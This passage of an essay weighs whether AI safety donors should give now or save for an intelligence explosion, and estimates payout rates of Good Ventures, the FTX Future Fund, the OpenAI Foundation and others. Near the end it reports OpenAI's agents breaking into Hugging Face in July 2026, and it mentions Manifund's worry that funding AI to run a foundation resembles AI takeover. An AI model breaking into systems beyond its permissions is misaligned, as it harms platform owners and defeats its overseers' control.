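Manifund doubts that saving will increase a donor's influence, because most future donors who expect an intelligence explosion already hold AI shares. In its example, a donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion. Manifund assumes that other donors, who have not yet started giving, have another $100 billion a year to give, also in AI shares. When the saver's fund has grown tenfold, theirs will have grown to $1 trillion a year, and the saver will provide only 1 percent of the total.

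The tenfold return doesn't affect that 1 percent, because it multiplies everyone's money equally. The saver loses influence because so many other donors start giving. Waiting can still be better on these numbers. The other donors' giving rises 1,000-fold, from $1 billion to $1 trillion a year, so by the test A × S > G^γ, waiting is better if γ is below one-third and grants are sure to keep mattering.

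The example probably exaggerates the competition for AI safety projects. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Nan Ransohoff estimates that new donors could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes, compared with total American giving of about $600 billion. Manifund's $100 billion is the top of that range, and its $1 trillion a year is more than all American giving today.

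A saver's share also depends on how fast the others spend. Suppose a donor holds 1 percent of the field's money and everyone earns the same return. If the other donors spend 60 percent of their money before the intelligence explosion and this donor spends nothing, the donor's share rises to about 2.5 percent. If everybody saves, the donor's share stays at 1 percent, and good projects go unfunded in the meantime. Donors who accept MacAskill's argument should therefore save less if they expect many others to accept it too.

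Jeff Kaufman, who helps run a project to detect pandemics early, made a similar case for giving before new money arrives in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). He imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or split it equally between the two years. The second $100,000 would raise the charity's funding by 9 percent if given this year, but by only 1 percent if given next year. At γ = 1, it would do nearly nine times as much good this year as it would next year, and at γ = 0.5, about three times as much.

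Kaufman wrote this from experience, as he wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, before Open Philanthropy began funding it. He also said the argument could fail if Anthropic collapsed, its stock-market listing took years, or its employees preferred other causes.

The listing came sooner than the June 2027 median date on the prediction market Kaufman cited, but Anthropic is worth about five times the $300 billion he mentioned. A donor who had been able to hold its shares for that year could have turned the $100,000 into as much as $500,000. In Kaufman's example, giving the $500,000 later would still do less good than giving the $100,000 early if γ = 1, but more if γ = 0.5. Most of the new donors' money hasn't arrived yet, so the advantage of giving before them may last until employees can sell in 2027.

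MacAskill and Davidson agree that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. This may be because a small donor, unlike a donor with $10 billion, can put everything into the best current opportunities without using them up.

### How fast organizations can absorb money

According to Manifund, MacAskill estimates that the opportunities worth funding now total "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". Manifund thinks there are many more. It points to the $20 billion it expects campaigns and their supporters to spend on the 2026 American elections, and suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting program, in which chosen individuals make grants.

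Neither suggestion measures how much money AI safety organizations could use. The $20 billion is the total cost of the elections, which is little evidence of how much an extra dollar would achieve. American law also bars foundations and donor-advised funds from funding candidates' campaigns. Manifund would benefit directly from a gift to its program.

The field's recent growth is better evidence. By one July 2026 estimate, donors will give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits this year, and the total has been rising by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, they would give roughly $13 billion from 2027 to 2029. If a tenth of Ransohoff's estimated $370 billion in new philanthropic assets went to AI safety, 5 percent of that tenth would be $1.9 billion, and 30 to 50 percent would be $11 billion to $19 billion. Growth at the recent pace would therefore reach Manifund's range, but the field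 would be spending more than $6 billion a year by 2029, and nobody has shown that it could spend that much effectively.

The same estimate puts the whole cost of funding these nonprofits until superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) at about $7 billion in present value. Present value here means the sum that a donor would have to invest today to cover all the later grants. The calculation starts with spending of $1.5 billion a year, lets it grow 1.6-fold each year, and assumes that the invested money doubles each year. If payments continue indefinitely, the cost is

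$1.5 billion / ln(2 / 1.6) = $6.7 billion.

The result depends heavily on the assumed returns. If investments grew 1.7-fold a year instead of doubling, the cost would be $25 billion. At 1.6-fold or less, no finite sum would be enough unless the payments had an end date.

Suppose superintelligence arrives in five years and the field has $100 billion today, close to the estimate's lower figure for the money AI safety will eventually receive. If investments double every year, funding the nonprofits until then takes $4.5 billion, or 4.5 percent of the money. If they earn 5 percent a year, it takes $26 billion, or 26 percent. Changing only the assumed return can therefore produce a gap nearly as large as the one between MacAskill's and Manifund's figures, so they may disagree less about today's organizations than it appears.

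The July estimate, which its author considers very uncertain, implies that the field should spend more now, even though most of its money will have to be saved for later. Another $1 billion for safety nonprofits would cut the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. Spending the same present value on computing power during the intelligence explosion would cut it by about 0.04 points, or perhaps 0.1 if the money was very well invested in the meantime.

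MacAskill makes a similar allowance. He says a donor can make ordinary grants, invest to give more later, or spend now on ways to give faster and better at the crucial time. He thinks the third option will often look best. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already provide much of this preparation, because new organizations need time to find a useful role and earn trust, and donors learn from seeing which of their grants succeed. If Manifund is right, a donor following MacAskill's advice would make many of the grants Manifund recommends.

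Waiting also requires a fund to increase its giving very abruptly. A $1 billion fund that follows the 5 percent plan gives about $15 million a year until the end of 2029. If its investments grow tenfold and it then spends everything over two years, it must give about $4.9 billion a year, more than 300 times as much. Manifund doubts that donors can jump from small gifts to huge ones and do it well, and names the billionaire MacKenzie Scott as the best-known person to have tried.

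AI workers could read applications and write research plans, but some kinds of learning take months or years no matter how much AI labor a donor can buy. MacAskill worries that this could defeat the whole argument. In the comments on Manifund's reply, David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, gave the examples of growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks this work should happen well before AGI, because he expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI approaches.

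### Whether money works after takeoff

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Denkenberger quotes, called MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz argues that if a donor waits, "either you will already be dead or we will have collectively already lost", or humanity will be winning and funding will be abundant. In each case, he says, the best moments for influencing events will have passed. He also objects that investing in AI companies may speed up the danger.

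This argument assumes the intelligence explosion would be over before anyone could spend money during it. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* describes a century of technological progress in a few years, which could leave time for grants before the outcome was settled. But a donor would need cash ready and a plan for spending it, since a year's delay could use up much of that time.

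Computing power is the most concrete use for the savings. Donors could rent chips to run AI systems that do safety research, test safety methods or train models. The July estimate tentatively allocates most of the field's money to computing power, and suggests that the equivalent of tens of billions of dollars today could still be useful. It also warns that the idea has received little study and that donors may be unable to buy computing power when they need it. AI companies would have strong reasons to keep their best models and chips for their own research, so donors might need to sign contracts in advance, which would turn part of the savings into committed spending.

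Manifund has a different worry about power. MacAskill suggests that a donor might eventually let "some aligned AI" run a foundation. Manifund says that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment (the problem of making AI act as people intend) sounds like letting AI take over. It would rather spend while people still have influence, using today's AI for the parts of the work it can already do. A donor who expects to trust AI systems by 2030 can give this objection less weight, but that trust depends on safety research having already succeeded.

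Shorter timelines don't settle whether donors should spend now or save, either. Davidson pointed out in Forethought's newsletter in November that recent evidence for shorter timelines also makes an intelligence explosion more likely. This evidence suggests donors have less time to prepare, but it also gives them more reason to save some money if money keeps its value during the explosion.

The most ambitious growth forecasts don't make the case for saving much more secure. The July estimate suggests that a donor who invests extremely well, borrows to invest and avoids tax could increase its expected share of the world's wealth 400-fold by the time superintelligence arrives. Its author calls the figure unstable and attributes a factor of about 15 to average AI investments. The rest would have to come from choosing better investments and borrowing.

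Critics of the figure replied that borrowing can wipe out a fund if events differ even slightly from the forecast, and that the best investments can't take unlimited money. They also disputed the claim that two AI hedge funds had recently been growing about fivefold a year. The strategy couldn't work for everyone. If $100 billion in AI safety money grew 400-fold relative to the world's wealth, it would equal $40 trillion today, about 27 times Anthropic's current market value.

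Denkenberger noted that MacAskill hardly discusses risk on the podcast. A bet with a 10 percent chance of a hundredfold gain and a 90 percent chance of losing everything returns ten times the money on average, but leaves most donors who take it with nothing to spend during the intelligence explosion.

### Survival or a better future

Carol N, who wrote Manifund's reply, thinks MacAskill and Mowshowitz disagree partly because they have different aims. Mowshowitz wants above all to prevent a catastrophe. MacAskill believes some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so aiming for the best of them could be worth more than making survival more likely.

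Suppose the value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by the average quality of a surviving future, measured as a share of the best possible one. If the chance of survival is 80 percent and average quality is 10 percent, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 points of value, while raising average quality by one point adds 0.8. The two improvements would be worth the same if average quality were 80 percent.

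Donors who care mainly about survival have reason to choose a high payout rate now, because they have to act before the danger arrives, while those who want to improve the futures in which humanity survives may be able to wait until the choices are clearer. In the October episode, MacAskill and Taylor discussed problems beyond AI takeover and ways to spend money after superintelligence.

But aiming for a better future supports saving only if the important choices are still open when the donor spends the money. MacAskill and Davidson discuss a future in which only a small elite has access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. If that elite gained lasting control early in the intelligence explosion, a donor trying to prevent this would have needed to fund laws and institutions beforehand, just as a donor trying to prevent extinction would have needed to spend early.

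## What AI safety funders have done when their assets rose and fell

No large AI safety funder has published a payout formula like Yale's, so an outsider can only compare each funder's spending with its assets at the time and look for the rule that fits best. For Good Ventures, the comparison covers both a crash and a boom.

### Good Ventures in 2022

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended about $400 million in grants in 2021, mostly from Good Ventures' money. It aimed to double that in 2022 and triple it by 2025. But its chief executive, Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. It still gave more than $650 million that year.

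Berger and Favaloro (2022) explain in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* that Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million to charities that GiveWell recommends. It cut this to $350 million because its assets had fallen by about 40 percent in the first half of the year. The reduced amount was still $50 million more than in 2021.

Moskovitz and Tuna's spending rose by about 60 percent while their assets nearly halved, so their payout rate roughly tripled. The rate itself is much harder to estimate. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* suggests that donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, had close to $50 billion at their peak. It cites Forbes's estimate that $24 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. If most of the other $26 billion was Moskovitz and Tuna's,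 they paid out about 1.5 percent of their assets in 2021 and about 5 percent in 2022. Either rate could easily be wrong by half, since Bloomberg's estimate of Moskovitz's wealth was about twice Forbes's.

Giving more after such a loss was reasonable because the payout rate had been so low. In a simulation Berger and Favaloro describe, the best plan was to spend 8 to 10 percent of the remaining global health money each year. A 9 percent target for the whole fund would have fallen from about $2.3 billion to $1.2 billion in the crash, which is still three times what the funder gave in 2021. A hybrid rule that put about two-thirds of the weight on the previous year's spending and the rest on the 9 percent target would have produced the $650 million.

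Giving then leveled off after passing $750 million in 2023, according to Berger. In 2025 it grew by more than half to over $1 billion, which implies roughly $700 million in 2024. The abandoned goal of tripling by 2025 would have meant $1.2 billion, so the crash delayed the growth by perhaps a year. Holding a budget roughly level after a loss and raising it after a gain resembles Dybvig's rule, but Dybvig's fund would have bought safe assets to guarantee the budget. Good Ventures could do without that guarantee mainly because it had been spending so little of its wealth.

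### The higher bar

Coefficient Giving also controls its spending with a funding bar, the minimum good each dollar must do for a grant to be worth making. If it raises the bar, fewer grants qualify and the money lasts longer. At a bar of 1,000x, each dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health program meets this bar if it saves a year of healthy life for every $100 it spends.

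The bar for global health and wellbeing rose from about 1,100x–1,200x in July 2022 to about 2,100x in October 2023. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) attributes the 2023 increase partly to declining assets, and also to changes in how money was divided between causes and the discovery of better projects.

A higher bar affects some causes much more than others. In Berger and Favaloro's hypothetical example, a bed-net charity's first $10 million has a return of 1,100x and its next $10 million a return of 1,000x. For a malaria-treatment research charity, the returns are 2,000x and 500x, because it would soon run out of specialists to hire. If these are the values of an extra dollar at budgets of $10 million and $20 million, γ is about 0.14 for nets and 2 for research. Raising the bar by 10 percent would then cut spending on nets by half but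 spending on research by only 5 percent.

AI safety research also depends on scarce specialists, so a funder that supports both AI safety and global health should let its global health budget absorb most of a market loss. This partly protects AI safety groups that share a funder with a more scalable cause, but not those whose funder supports only AI safety.

### FTX

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and quickly became a major funder of AI safety. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned. They wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they were "unable to perform our work or process grants". Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* describes charities that suddenly lost promised payments they had been relying on.

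Many of these charities turned to Open Philanthropy, whose own assets had recently fallen by nearly half. It invited applications from grantees hurt by the collapse, but did not promise to replace what they had lost. It also paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building while it worked out a new bar for funding. During the pause it honored its existing grants and paid to prevent damaging disruption at its most important grantees. This is much what a funder would do if it followed the soft-norm model for new grants and Dybvig's rule for existing ones.

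To set the new bar, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the grants it had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's. It estimated that about 55 percent of its own grants, by value, would have passed. Staff also calculated how much they could spend each year if the money for these areas had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5 percent real return, that would be 7.6 percent of the starting fund each year for 20 years, or 5.2 percent for 50 years. They concluded that spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace, which implies a rate of about 4 percent at the time. The payout rule closest to this approach is Merton's for a known end date, with the date decades away.

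Some of the damage at FTX was specific to fraud. An honest donor whose shares fall by 75 percent still has a quarter of the money. Grants the donor has already paid are normally safe too, whereas a bankrupt company's creditors may try to recover its past gifts. A grantee can examine a donor's investments for market risk but is unlikely to uncover fraud at an exchange that deceived its own customers.

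Relying on unpaid promises is risky even when the donor is honest. If FTX had been honest and its value had fallen by 95 percent, most grantees waiting for later payments would have been in nearly the same position. They would also have had the same trouble finding money elsewhere, because technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell in the same year. Anthropic's employees and founders are honest donors as far as anyone knows, but a laboratory that hires staff in the expectation that their pledges will be paid takes a similar risk.

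### Faster giving since 2024

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It now expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Good Ventures' available assets grew much more slowly over this period, rising by about 50 percent between the end of 2023 and December 2025. A fund that paid out a constant share of its assets would have raised its AI safety budget by about half, so most of the increase must have come from a higher payout rate or a larger share for AI safety.

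Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster mainly because AI timelines have shortened and organizations need to be built up before new donors arrive. Neither reason depends on how much Good Ventures' shares have gained.

Staffing limited Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants in 2024. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) acknowledges that the technical AI safety team started slowly before raising its grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The team invited proposals on particular research topics and simplified its approval process. A typical AI safety or biosecurity grant now needs approval from one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety within 12 days of the first conversation about the grant.

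A member of the technical team said that the good done per dollar stayed about the same as the team's grants more than tripled. That suggests a γ close to zero over this range, far below the 2 in Berger and Favaloro's example. The evidence is weak, because it comes from the people who chose the grants and the research hasn't had long to prove useful. If they are right, a shortage of grantmakers limited spending in 2024, and a funder that hired more of them could have raised its payout rate earlier without accepting worse projects.

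Plans also changed faster than any smoothing formula would allow. In a March 2026 letter, the chief executive warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September it was on course to nearly triple. Many of the new grants cover multiple years, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organization. If the expected donors don't appear, these groups will probably look to Good Ventures for renewals.

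### The $1 billion for GiveWell

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving promised $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. Seven months later, it raised this to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a "one-off surge" and attributes it mainly to money that Coefficient Giving expects from Good Ventures and other donors in later years. Coefficient Giving warns that this money depends on the prices of "some extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive.

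The decision is nearly the opposite of Yale's approach. Yale waits for a gain to appear in its accounts and then spends it over several years, while Coefficient Giving is spending more because of gains that mostly belong to other people, who can't yet sell their shares. The closest theoretical case is Milevsky and Huang's retiree, who spends savings faster because a pension will arrive later. Coefficient Giving wants total spending on global health to be smooth over time, so donors with cash should give first and donors with locked-up shares should give later.

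Two other reasons for faster spending apply however much new donors give. Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster, and its advisers now defer more to that wish. Coefficient Giving also expects that transformative AI, if managed safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health grants. Shorter timelines therefore raise the payout rate for global health as well as for AI safety.

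With more to spend, Coefficient Giving halved its global health bar from 2,000x to 1,000x. GiveWell had set its own bar at 8 times the value of its benchmark, cash transfers to poor people, in late 2025, and has since lowered it to 6 times. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and may reach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. If its set of possible grants stayed the same, a bar that fell by a quarter while spending rose 2.4-fold implies

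γ = ln(8/6) / ln(1,000/418) = 0.33.

The true value is probably higher, because cuts in government aid left more good projects unfunded, which kept the bar from falling further. AI safety funders don't publish their bars in comparable units, so nobody can make the same estimate for their grants.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) breaks the expected money into three uncertain factors: the value of the assets, the share that donors give soon, and the share of those gifts that goes to global health. It says a total much larger than its forecast is as likely as one that is low or zero. Suppose each factor is equally likely to be double or half its central estimate, independently of the others. The average total is then almost twice the central estimate, but half the time the total is half the central estimate or less. A funder that budgeted for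 the average would have an even chance of receiving about a quarter of that amount or less.

Coefficient Giving accepts this risk and plans to change course if necessary. This should be fairly easy in global health, since it has told GiveWell not to expect $1 billion every year. It will be harder in AI safety, where much of the money pays for permanent staff at growing organizations.

Announcing plans can also affect other donors. Berger thought the tentative $500 million plan for 2022 had led some of them to give less, and GiveWell was left with a funding gap when the plan shrank. AI safety could now face a similar gap if small donors conclude that it has all the money it needs.

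### New foundations start slowly

The OpenAI Foundation's predecessor granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Grants totaled $41 million in 2025, of which $40.5 million went to 208 American community organizations, as described in the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, as part of a $25 billion commitment with no time frame.

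The OpenAI Foundation has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a December report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. That is about $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of its $167 billion stake. In the earlier comparison of permanent funds, even the most patient trustees would spend 1.6 percent of Elm Wealth's portfolio. At the foundation's current pace, the $25 billion would take about 17 years to spend, and only part of it is for AI resilience.

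A low payout rate is easier to defend for a foundation that is only a year old and holds shares in a private company. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb endowed the Navigation Fund with about $1 billion. It granted $4 million in its first year and more than $60 million in 2025, so its payout rate rose from roughly 0.4 to 6 percent. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, was in a similar position in 2021, when Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency reportedly worth $665 million. A small organization can't usefully spend that much in a year, and until it sells the coins, it can't be sure how much it has.

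The table below shows estimated payout rates. The estimates for Good Ventures are based on the assumptions that its assets were about $13 billion at the end of 2023 and 50 percent higher two years later, and that other donors supplied $200 million of Coefficient Giving's total in both 2025 and 2026.

| Funder and year | Assets | Grants | Rough payout rate | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, 2021 | $26 billion | $0.4 billion | 1.5% | Below most permanent rules |
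| Good Ventures, 2022 | $13 billion | $0.65 billion | 5% | Hybrid, catching up with its target |
| Good Ventures, 2025 | $20 billion | $0.8 billion | 4% | Fixed percentage of a permanent fund |
| Good Ventures, 2026 | $20 billion | $1.8 billion | 9% | Spending ahead of expected income |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | $167 billion | $0.04 billion | 0.02% | None |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | $167 billion | $1.5 billion a year | 0.9% | Below most permanent rules |
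| Navigation Fund, 2025 | $1 billion | $0.06 billion | 6% | Fixed percentage |

The 2026 estimate for Good Ventures, 9 percent, is the least certain, because it counts promises as well as payments and leaves out this year's gains on the couple's Anthropic stake. If their assets have doubled, the rate is about 4.5 percent. The unadjusted 9 percent is what Merton's rule gives a funder with γ = 1 that expects its grants to matter for another 11 years on average. It is well above a university's rate but below the 14 percent the rule gives if the median is five years.

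### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff projects $37 billion a year in giving by multiplying $370 billion in new philanthropic assets by a 10 percent payout rate. The assets include about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees. Ransohoff considers 10 percent conservative because foundations pay out 5 to 9 percent a year on average and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 percent. The upper figure of about $100 billion a year assumes that the companies double in value and donors pay out 15 percent.

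In Asterisk's discussion of the essay, Berger called 10 percent "not a crazy assumption" but stressed that the total depends on the value of two companies. The political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that wealthy people in earlier booms gave away only 1 to 1.5 percent of their personal wealth a year, so that figure is a better guide to the founders' revocable pledges than to money already in a foundation.

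Using a separate payout rate for each group gives a total of roughly $15 billion a year, less than half of Ransohoff's figure. The OpenAI Foundation would give about $2 billion at 0.9 percent, the founders about $1.4 billion at 1.5 percent, and the employees' donor-advised funds about $12 billion at 20 percent. Almost four-fifths of the total would therefore come from the donor-advised funds, the smallest of the three pools.

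The employees' rate is uncertain too. Fortune (2026) reports that American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year. But Reich notes that this average combines people who empty their accounts within a few years with people who leave the money there for life. New donors without a strategy may well be in the second group.

The next table shows yearly giving at different payout rates if AI valuations change and the donors still hold all their shares.

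| Payout rate | Valuations fall 75% | Valuations fall 50% | No change | Valuations double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $5.6 billion | $11 billion |
| 5% | $4.6 billion | $9.3 billion | $19 billion | $37 billion |
| 10% | $9.3 billion | $19 billion | $37 billion | $74 billion |
| 15% | $14 billion | $28 billion | $56 billion | $111 billion |

Ransohoff's range covers only the better outcomes. Donors who sold half their shares before a 75 percent fall would keep about 63 percent of their money, compared with 25 percent if they had sold none.

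Some of this money pays for checks on the companies whose shares produced it, so a crash could also reduce funding for those checks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. If a tenth of the new giving went to AI safety, it would provide $3.7 billion a year on Ransohoff's assumptions. If valuations fell by 75 percent and donors paid out 1.5 percent, that tenth would provide only about $140 million, less than Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2024.
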